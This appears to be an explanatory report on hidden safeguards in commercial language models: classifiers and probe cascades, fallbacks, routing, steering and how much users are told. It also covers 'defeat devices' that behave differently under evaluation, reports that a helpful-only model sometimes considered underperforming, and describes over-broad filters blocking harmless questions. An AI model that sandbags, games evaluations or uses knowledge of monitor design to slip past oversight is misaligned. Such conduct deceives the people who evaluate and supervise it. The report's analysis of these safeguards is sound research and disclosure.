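# Hidden safeguards in deployed language models and their cost in capability

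## From model weights to the answer a user sees

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards to prevent misuse. Some are trained into the model, and others operate outside it. Safeguards can also make the model less useful to people who mean no harm, and providers have not always told users when one was active. Many users suspect that the public model is a restricted version of a better one that the company keeps for itself or for favoured customers.

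In April 2026, users of Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) collected the complaints, including a post in which a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Users speculated that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model then in testing. Anthropic replied that it had changed the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, Claude Code, and denied that Mythos or a shortage of computing power was the cause. Subscribers to OpenAI's ChatGPT had made a similar complaint in September 2025. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, wrote of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley,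 confirmed in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional messages to another model.

Complaints like these combine three separate questions: whether a hidden mechanism exists, whether it reduces what the model can do for the user, and whether someone outside the company could tell. In the ChatGPT case, the switching was real, but the answers did not necessarily get worse, since some of the diverted messages went to a model that reasons at greater length. In the Claude case, the answers may well have got worse, but because of a setting that users could change back. Company documents can establish that a mechanism exists, but measuring its effect on capability requires comparing the model with the mechanism on and off, which usually only the company can do.

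### The path of a request

A company trains a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model, and users reach the model through a service built around those weights. Providers do not publish the whole design. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, leaves out details that could help attackers. The published parts are enough to follow one request through a composite system, though the order of the steps varies between products and some steps overlap.

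Suppose a developer asks why a network program crashes on a malformed message and wants a short script that reproduces the crash. This is ordinary debugging, but it also resembles an early step in writing an attack.

The service may first check the user's account. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, describes account-level checks that could block a user from that model until the user joined a programme for vetted customers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of security questions from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same sentence to the same model and get different answers. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw) by default, and 92% for users in Daybreak Blue, the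 company's access programme for defenders.

The provider then adds its own text. Most chat products place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and the provider can add to it during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this "response steering". If the system detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, it can insert further instructions to the model. Such an instruction could lead the model to give the developer a general explanation of crashes but no script. Because of added text, a model can also behave differently in an app than through the API, the interface programmers use. When Anthropic found that one of its 2026 models had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it addressed most of the problem by rewriting its claude.ai system prompt and left the training fix for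 later models.

The request also passes through a safety classifier, a separate model or a small detector called a probe that checks requests or answers and can trigger a block or a switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage system for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a trained language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. A classifier that finds nothing causes at most a short delay. Classifiers do more harm when they produce false positives by flagging harmless requests, and a request for a script that crashes a network program is a plausible example. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously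 and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

A provider can block a flagged request or hand it to another, usually less capable, model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* lists blocked responses among the company's safety measures. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged Fable 5 request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Through the API, the service blocked the request and returned a reason, unless the developer had set up a fallback. OpenAI rerouted some flagged requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, and at first only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message about it. A later OpenAI help page describes a variant in which the user sees that extra checks are taking time and can retry with a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. How much a fallback worsens the answer depends on how much the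 two models differ on that particular task, and for an easy question they may not differ at all. Providers also switch models for reasons other than safety. GPT-5 in ChatGPT launched as a system of several models behind a router, which, as Fortune (2025) reported, turned to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it.

The chosen model then generates the answer. Its own training may lead it to decline, or to explain the crash but leave out the script. A low reasoning effort setting can make the answer shallower even when no safeguard is involved. The provider can also alter the model's internal computation during this step, using methods described below.

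The last checks cover the output. In Astra, classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If these suggest harmful content, the service stops sending text to the user while a second check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. On long tasks, such checks can interrupt the model late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks against Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. OpenAI warned Astra's users that checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

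In the end, the developer receives text, perhaps with a notice about how it was produced. If the text is vague, any of these steps may be the cause, or the model may lack the information to answer.

### Inside the weights, around them, and while the model runs

In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) group methods of restricting a model by stage: control over the training data, control through learning, and control over the deployed system. For assessing lost capability, it is more useful to group safeguards by where they sit once the model is deployed.

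Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights by filtering the training data or through safety training. Filtering aims to keep the model from ever learning, for example, how to grow a dangerous virus. It works only if the filter catches nearly all the relevant text, and a developer who discovers after training that it missed too much must retrain the model at great expense. Safety training changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests or handles them differently. Siddiqui and colleagues stress that such training mostly suppresses an ability rather than removing it, so further training or a clever prompt can bring it back. Whether safety training also reduces general ability, an effect called the safety tax, is a separate dispute. To measure abilities that trained refusals would hide, developers keep a helpful-only model, a version without training to refuse harmful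 requests, for internal testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both used such versions in their 2026 biology tests, since a model that refuses a question otherwise scores as if it could not answer. However, Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks.

Classifiers, fallbacks and added prompts operate outside the model's weights and leave them unchanged. The provider can therefore easily restore the full model for a vetted customer by switching these safeguards off. They are useless once someone else has a copy of the weights, because that person can run the model without them.

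Between these two, the provider can change the model's computation while it runs, without altering the stored weights. Anthropic named two techniques of this type, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, when it first described a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that users would not see. Willison (2026) preserves the passage.

Each layer of a language model turns the text it is processing into a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that the provider adds to the activations at a chosen layer to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. For example, if the activations are (3, 1, 2) and a behaviour corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activations score 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along that direction. Adding the direction multiplied by −2 gives (1.8, −0.6, 2), which scores 0.6, so the behaviour should become weaker. Real models have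 thousands of numbers per layer, and useful directions overlap, so steering strongly against one behaviour can disturb others. Siddiqui and colleagues write that steering can only suppress an ability, and that most such interventions seem less effective than prompting the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning in which a developer trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. Instead of multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, the model multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are the two thin matrices that make up the adapter. Suppose W leaves a two-number input unchanged, A is the row (1, 1) and B is the column (0.5, −0.5). For the input (1, 2), A gives the sum 3, B turns this into (1.5, −1.5), and the output is (2.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 2). A full-size matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about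 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A eight rows) holds 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

Developers mostly use both techniques to improve models or adapt them to a task. But an adapter is small enough to attach for one request and leave off for the next, so a provider could train one on mediocre answers to a certain kind of question and attach it whenever a classifier detects such a question. The user would still be using the model named on the screen, at least in the sense that its original weights were in use.

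### Underlying and delivered capability

Underlying capability is what a model can do when no safeguard outside its weights intervenes. Delivered capability is what a given user receives from the whole deployed system, including its safeguards.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how far the answers users see can differ from what a model's weights can produce. Anthropic released it to the general public and released the same weights, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners as Mythos 5. One of the company's tests used flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model received 50 categories of crash and had to turn one into a working exploit that read a secret and copied it to another directory. The test environment lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Opus 4.8, which handles flagged Fable 5 requests,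 succeeded in 8.8%.

Anthropic did not publish a separate Fable 5 score. Its classifiers fired so consistently across the cybersecurity tests that it called Fable 5's performance there "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8. A member of the public who attempted this task in the app could thus expect a score near 8.8%. Through the API, which blocks flagged requests by default, the score would presumably be close to zero. In both cases, the underlying weights would still be capable of 88.4%.

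In this case, users are right to suspect that the public product is a restrained copy of a better one. Anthropic described the arrangement on the day of release. The company reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But nearly all of a security researcher's sessions may involve fallback, so the average is a poor guide to their experience. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is dated September 1 and again describes one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards.

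## What makes a safeguard hidden

Anthropic described Fable 5's fallbacks on the day of release, and its apps also show a notice each time one happens. These are separate disclosures. A company can announce that it sends some requests to another model and still not tell users when it reroutes theirs. If users then complain about a secret safeguard and the company links to an old blog post, both may be right, because the company disclosed that the safeguard existed but the users could not tell that it had acted on them.

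Together, the two disclosures give a rough scale of how hidden a safeguard is. Suppose a toxicologist selects a model in a chatbot and asks how a pesticide affects the nervous system, but a less capable model writes the reply.

- If the safeguard is undisclosed, the company has published nothing about such switches and the reply looks like any other.
- If it is policy-only, the company has published that it switches some requests, but this reply still looks like any other.
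- If it is traceable, the reply comes without a notice, but the toxicologist can find out by asking the model or opening a log.
- If it is announced, a notice comes with the reply.

The safeguard that Anthropic described at Fable 5's launch in June 2026 was policy-only and was designed to act without the user noticing. None of the cases below was undisclosed throughout, which is unsurprising because a safeguard that the company never mentions and nobody discovers leaves no public record.

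A safeguard's place on the scale can differ between an app and the API, and can change from month to month. Disclosed policies also vary in how much they reveal. A company that names the trigger and the replacement model discloses far more than one that mentions only "automated protections". The scale measures only what a user can learn. An announced fallback to a much weaker model may leave the toxicologist worse off than an undisclosed switch to one as good as the original.

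### Defeat devices

For about fifty years, emissions law has used the term "defeat device" for a hidden component that detects when a car is being tested and changes how the engine runs, so that the car pollutes less in the laboratory than on the road. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing one. Emilio Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) extends the term to AI systems that have a discriminator that detects an evaluation, a concealed change in behaviour, and a gap between the results in evaluation and in ordinary use.

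The formal version starts with a model M, the inputs it receives in evaluation, the inputs it receives in deployment, and φ, the evaluation's stated pass criterion. M has a defeat device if some measurable property π of the input meets three conditions:

1. Discriminator: π occurs at different rates in the two settings, or P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π).
2. Concealed swap: the model's outputs differ systematically with π, or M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operators have declared π as a trigger.
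3. Gap: the model does better on the stated criterion in evaluation, or E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0.

For example, let π mean that a question is multiple-choice, which is true of 90% of the questions in a benchmark and 1% of the questions users ask. A model that gets 85% of multiple-choice questions right and 70% of the others will score 83.5% on the benchmark and about 70.2% in use, a gap of about 13 points. If nobody has declared the format as a trigger, all three conditions hold.

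The definition does not require intent, so it covers both a switch that an operator installs and one that the model acquires in training. Ferrara opens with an example from April 2025, when Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a leaderboard based on head-to-head comparisons of answers. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public as Llama-4 Maverick.

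Ferrara explicitly excludes safety filters that openly refuse from the definition of a defeat device. If a model declines a request and explains that it looks like an attempt to get around its rules, the trigger is declared, so the swap is not concealed and the second condition fails. Ferrara holds that the third condition fails too, because the operator intends the model to refuse in deployment just as it does in the test. This second reason seems weaker, because it depends on the evaluation counting a refusal as a success, as a safety test would. If the evaluation measures helpfulness and contains few requests that the filter would catch, a declared filter can still leave the model performing better on the test than in use. An honest filter therefore differs from a defeat device mainly in that it is not concealed.

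Silent weakening is harder to classify because it is usually triggered by the subject of the request rather than the presence of a test. Suppose a provider lowers the quality of answers on a restricted subject from 80 points to 40. The subject comes up in one request in a thousand, and never in a popular benchmark. The trigger therefore fires at different rates in the benchmark and in use, so the first condition holds. The benchmark score is 80 and the average in use is 79.96, so the third condition holds for any Δ up to 0.04. If the provider has not declared the trigger, this counts as a defeat device under the formula, although the average gap is trivial. The gap is 40 points for a user who works only on the restricted subject.

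Ferrara's verbal description gives a different result because it requires a discriminator that detects evaluations, and a subject filter detects subjects. This description seems closer to what was wrong with Volkswagen's software, which existed to deceive testers. Under it, silent weakening involves a concealed swap but becomes a defeat device only if the provider treats evaluators differently, for instance by exempting known testers' accounts.

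For the purposes of this report, the second condition also has a loophole. It depends on whether the operator has declared the trigger, and does not clearly require a declaration each time the trigger fires. A company that published a precise description of its silent weakening could argue that it had met the requirement, even though no affected user ever saw a notice. The definition was designed to protect evaluations. Whether the person who asked the question can tell what happened is a separate issue, and three cases show how much that can vary.

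### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI announced its plan to move sensitive conversations to another model almost four weeks before the complaints of September 2025. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a blog post of September 2, said the company would "soon begin" to route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. The stated reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

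On September 27 a user reported on X that ChatGPT was diverting messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. The evidence was telemetry, the technical data that accompanies a conversation. A day later, another user published 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025). In the diverted exchanges, the telemetry included a field showing that an "autoswitcher" was on and another listing gpt-5-chat-safety as the responding model.

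Lex had given ChatGPT a persona called Nexus, and many of the diverted messages were friendly remarks to Nexus or questions about it. For example, the selected model handled "Distil that last reply for me", while the safety model handled "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex concluded that the router reacted to any sign of an emotional relationship with the model and had little to do with distress.

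The telemetry is good evidence that the switch happened, but weaker evidence of what caused it. All 48 exchanges came from one user with an unusual way of addressing the model, and Lex used another language model to analyse them. The paired messages differ in both the praise and the name. They may also have followed different exchanges, and OpenAI had described its router as choosing a model based on the context of the conversation, so something said earlier could have contributed.

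But the broader claim about scope does not depend on Lex's data, because OpenAI soon confirmed it. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley describing the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress. Turley also said the routing could lead to "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra ...", whereas the September 2 post had mentioned only reasoning models. Lex was wrong to call the routing entirely undocumented, since OpenAI had announced a narrower version that used a different set of models. However, OpenAI had not told users when the routing began.

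Turley added that switches applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This made the router only barely traceable, because users had to suspect a switch before asking about it. Since routing worked message by message, the answer might also identify the model responding to the question rather than the one that had written the earlier reply. TechRadar noted at the time that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch had happened.

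OpenAI kept this arrangement when it changed which model received sensitive conversations. According to the October 3 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant had become as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling signs of distress. Sensitive conversations from users of the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model would therefore go to the quicker GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

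By then the routing was published policy. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an overview from the same month, describes both the routing and a second kind of automatic switch. OpenAI was building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18, and would direct anyone identified as a minor, or whose age was uncertain, to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Adults would be able to verify their age. An adult who hadn't asked for anything sensitive could therefore get a restricted service because the age estimate was wrong or uncertain.

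### GPT-5.3-Codex and the response log

In February 2026 a developer paying for OpenAI's Codex coding tool noticed that it had become slower during the afternoon and felt different. The developer turned on detailed logging and posted the result in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The selected model was GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log entry for a reply on the evening of February 12 listed gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The entry also had the status "completed" and an empty error field, so checking only for errors would not have revealed the mismatch.

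OpenAI had published an explanation for rerouting requests to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its internal risk framework, and the rerouting was one of the extra safeguards required at that rating. OpenAI said it expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that the system could flag legitimate security work and even activity unrelated to security. The log does not record why the developer's request went to GPT-5.2, so the link to the security checks is a plausible inference.

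Because the checks applied to accounts, a false positive was more serious than a single poor answer. A developer whom OpenAI had wrongly flagged could keep getting GPT-5.2 for ordinary programming until they verified their identity through the company's Trusted Access programme. A later commenter in the *Ask HN* thread reported that the rerouting was back even though they had completed verification. OpenAI wrote that it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases, partly because it recognised that the programme would not suit everyone.

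OpenAI promised to extend its notices from the test version of the command-line tool to its other Codex products within days. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes part of the plan, which was for the notice to tell users that security checks had caused the reroute and to link to the verification page. One participant in the thread accused the company of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and of locking people out.

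Most Codex users at the time could trace the safeguard, but only by finding the model's name in a log that few people would think to open. The forum thread also quotes a rule that let OpenAI temporarily revoke API developers' access to GPT-5.3-Codex after suspicious activity. Their requests would then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". A developer who lost access would therefore know at once, while a Codex subscriber with the same model and a similar problem might think the model was just performing poorly.

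### Fallback on each Claude surface

Anthropic reports fallbacks more prominently, although the form depends on how the user reaches the model. The company's own apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Opus 4.8 still handles flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity. Opus 5 now handles those about biology and chemistry, and a narrow set of requests about developing advanced language models.

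According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a block as a normal response with the status code 200, which means success, and not as an error. A field called stop_reason marks the block with the value "refusal". A second field usually gives the policy area, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", and a third holds a short explanation.

| Where the request comes from | What happens after a block | What shows it |
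|---|---|---|
| Claude on the web, mobile and desktop; Cowork, Code, Design, Microsoft 365 and Tag | An Opus model answers | A notice, a label on the answer, and a change in the model menu |
| The same apps with automatic switching off | The conversation pauses | The pause itself; the user can edit the message or send it to another model |
| API without a fallback | No usable answer | The value "refusal", usually with a policy area |
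| API with Anthropic's built-in fallback | Another model answers | The model's name, a marker at the point of the switch, and a record of each attempt |
| API, later messages in a conversation that has already fallen back | The fallback model may answer directly | The model's name and the usage record, with no marker |

The last row describes what Anthropic calls sticky routing. After a fallback, the API stores which model took over for about an hour and can send later messages in that conversation straight to it, to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. No model has declined the new message, so the response contains no marker of a switch. A developer who checks only for the marker will wrongly attribute these answers to Fable 5. A similar mistake is possible when the API streams an answer that is blocked midway, because the opening data names the model the developer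 requested and later data names the model that finished the answer.

These records are detailed, but they go to the developer. If a company builds a tutoring service on Fable 5 and a student's chemistry question falls back to Opus, the student will see a notice only if that company chose to display one. Evaluation tools can also relabel these events. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, supports the same fallbacks but records a final refusal under the more general label "content_filter".

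A notice also may not explain the cause. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the user switches back to Fable, the original request may set off the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. The API returns the same "refusal" value whether a classifier blocks a request or the model itself declines, so developers must check the policy area field to tell which happened. That field can be empty, which leaves the reason unclear.

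Anthropic blocks some requests without any fallback, including attempts to make the model reveal its internal reasoning. A developer can trigger this block by accident, for example by asking the model to write out its thoughts in a separate section before answering.

### Notes that the provider adds

A provider can also influence an answer by adding text that the user did not write, as in the "response steering" that Anthropic uses against spam and malware. This is harder to report than a change of model because a log of model names would not show it.

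OpenAI has described one such practice in ChatGPT, called safety summaries. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about worrying things that came up earlier, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation that would look harmless by itself. For example, if someone talks on Monday about harming themselves and on Thursday asks an apparently routine question about medicines, ChatGPT might use the note and answer more cautiously or refuse. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

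The existence of the notes is therefore public. But unless ChatGPT shows the note alongside the answer, a user is unlikely to connect Thursday's caution with Monday's conversation, so the safeguard is policy-only for that user. A notice may also do some harm in this case, because a message explaining that ChatGPT had recalled a conversation about self-harm could be distressing.

### Notices for current OpenAI and Google models

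OpenAI still uses errors for security checks in its API. *Cybersecurity checks* covers models including GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can suspend access, and further requests return the "cyber_policy" error. The suspension covers the whole organisation unless it has given each user a separate identifier, in which case OpenAI can restrict the individual user after warnings and a human review. OpenAI also checks individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain, and these requests can return an error after part of the answer has appeared.

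These errors are clear, but they reflect a decision about an account more than a judgement on a request. A developer learns that access is limited but may still have to work out which activity caused the restriction. Developers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can contact support to regain access before the seven-day restriction ends. OpenAI says the safeguards in Codex differ from those in the API, so these errors don't indicate what a Codex user will see.

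Google's filters for Gemini mostly block content, which is difficult to hide because the user receives no answer. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked request to the Gemini API returns an error with a code for the reason, such as "safety", "jailbreak" or "prohibited_content". AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, shows a "Content blocked" message, and users can hold the pointer over it to see the category of harm and the estimated probability. Developers can adjust several filters, which are off by default in recent models, but they can't adjust the protections against core harms such as child endangerment.

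Google Cloud uses a different format again, returning no answer to a blocked prompt and filling in a separate feedback field. Its *Safety and content filters* page lists the possible reason codes for that field. All these notices are for developers, so they don't show what someone using the Gemini app will see. Google also discloses safeguards at the level of policy. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on "inference-time safeguards and interventions", meaning measures that act while the model is in use. Readers of such a report can learn that the measures exist, but they need a notice or a log to find out whether one affected a particular answer.

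## How safety classifiers decide what to block

A user can learn from a notice or a log that a classifier flagged a request, but rarely what triggered the flag. Providers keep the classifiers private, but Anthropic and Google have published research on how they build them. This research helps explain why classifiers flag harmless questions and why these mistakes mainly affect certain kinds of user.

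### Rules, examples and a score

Anthropic's classifiers start from a list of rules in plain English, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and restricted ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the permitted categories essential because they keep the classifier from blocking too many harmless requests.

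Training a classifier takes far more examples than people could easily write, so language models write most of them. A helpful-only model produces requests in every category and then answers them, including the harmful ones. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them in ways attackers commonly use. They also add harmless material from contractors. Finally, they train a language model to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. To change what a classifier blocks, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and train again.

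The finished classifier returns a score, roughly the estimated probability that the text is harmful, and the service blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. In the 2025 system, one classifier scored the user's message and a second scored the answer as the model wrote it, updating the score after every token (a word or part of a word). If any score exceeded the threshold, the system cut the answer off.

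Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An early prototype tuned to resist attacks refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the model without classifiers, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

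The 0.38% figure represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the classifier covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the improved method with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the classifier enforces.

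### A probe in front of a larger classifier

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, and most conversations don't need it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, a cascade with the same basic design as the two-stage cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.

The first stage, a probe, adds very little compute because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a raw score z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2), the weights are (0.5, −1, 1) and the constant is −1. Then z = 1.5 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is about 0.82.

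Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the model but needs very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. To keep the probe from reacting to one odd word, they train it on scores averaged over 16 tokens and apply a running average when it is in use.

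If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's message and the answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 1.5, as above, and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.525, or a probability of about 0.37. If the threshold were 0.5, the answer would continue, and the user would have no reason to suspect that a second check had run.

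Anthropic ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so only about one escalated case in 110 would have ended in a refusal. The researchers compared it with three other designs:

| Design | Compute overhead (oldest design = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
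| Separate classifiers for the message and the answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But as the table shows, the oldest design refused only 0.073% of queries when the researchers retested it, so most of the drop seems to have come from something other than the cascade. One likely reason is that the team set the older design's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat for the new comparison, a tighter limit than in 2025. The cascade's clearest benefits are its low overhead and its resistance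 to attack. Testers found about 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the oldest design.

Google built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cascade with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides the rest. The probe can therefore flag a request by itself, whereas in Anthropic's system a high probe score only leads to a second check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash alone. Its weighted error was also lower, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since put probes based on this work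 into its Gemini products.

OpenAI's first stage for biology is simpler. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines only whether the content relates to biology, and if it does, a second check that uses more compute follows.

Kramár and colleagues are unusually explicit about which mistakes they most wanted to avoid. To choose a threshold, they gave a weight of 50 to flagging an ordinary harmless prompt, 5 to missing an attack and 2 to flagging a harmless prompt about security, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security prompts, and it missed 8.6% of short attack requests.

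The weights are only part of the reason for this gap, because harmless security questions also look a lot like attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no adjustable threshold when used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security ones. All these figures are error rates on test sets that the team assembled, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal rates on live traffic.

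### Ten harmful requests in a million

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It will flag about ten harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so around 98% of the flags will be mistakes. To reduce the mistaken flags to ten, the provider would need a false positive rate of 0.001%, fifty times lower.

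A provider may still think the classifier is worthwhile if 500 people get a slightly worse answer and one of the ten people making harmful requests was trying to make a weapon. But a single flag is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it, which matters when a provider restricts whole accounts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, which is hard to know. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would flag 990 of them and still only about 500 harmless ones.

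An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between topics. If 20,000 of the million requests concern biology and all 500 false positives are among them, the rate is 2.5% for biology requests and zero for all others. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

Small false-positive rates add up over long tasks. If each check on a harmless exchange has an independent 0.05% chance of a false positive, a session with 100 checks has about a 4.9% chance of at least one. A per-request rate is therefore hard to compare with Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, which is the share of sessions with a fallback.

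The amount of text matters too. Anthropic also checks files, memory, search results and material from connected services, so attaching a long document adds more text that could trigger the classifier. In an extreme case from Google's tests, one experimental probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless coding prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that the researchers had padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The rate probably rose because the probe based its score on the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer text has more chances to produce a high one. The probe that the team selected flagged only 1.2% of the long prompts.

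### The safety margin and the biology filter

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. The classifier allows only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

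Anthropic went further in biology and blocked almost the whole subject. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic said in its launch post that it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become better at practical science. For example, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This ability is useful in gene therapy, which uses such viruses to deliver treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

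As a result, the filter flagged basic school questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Soon afterwards, Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

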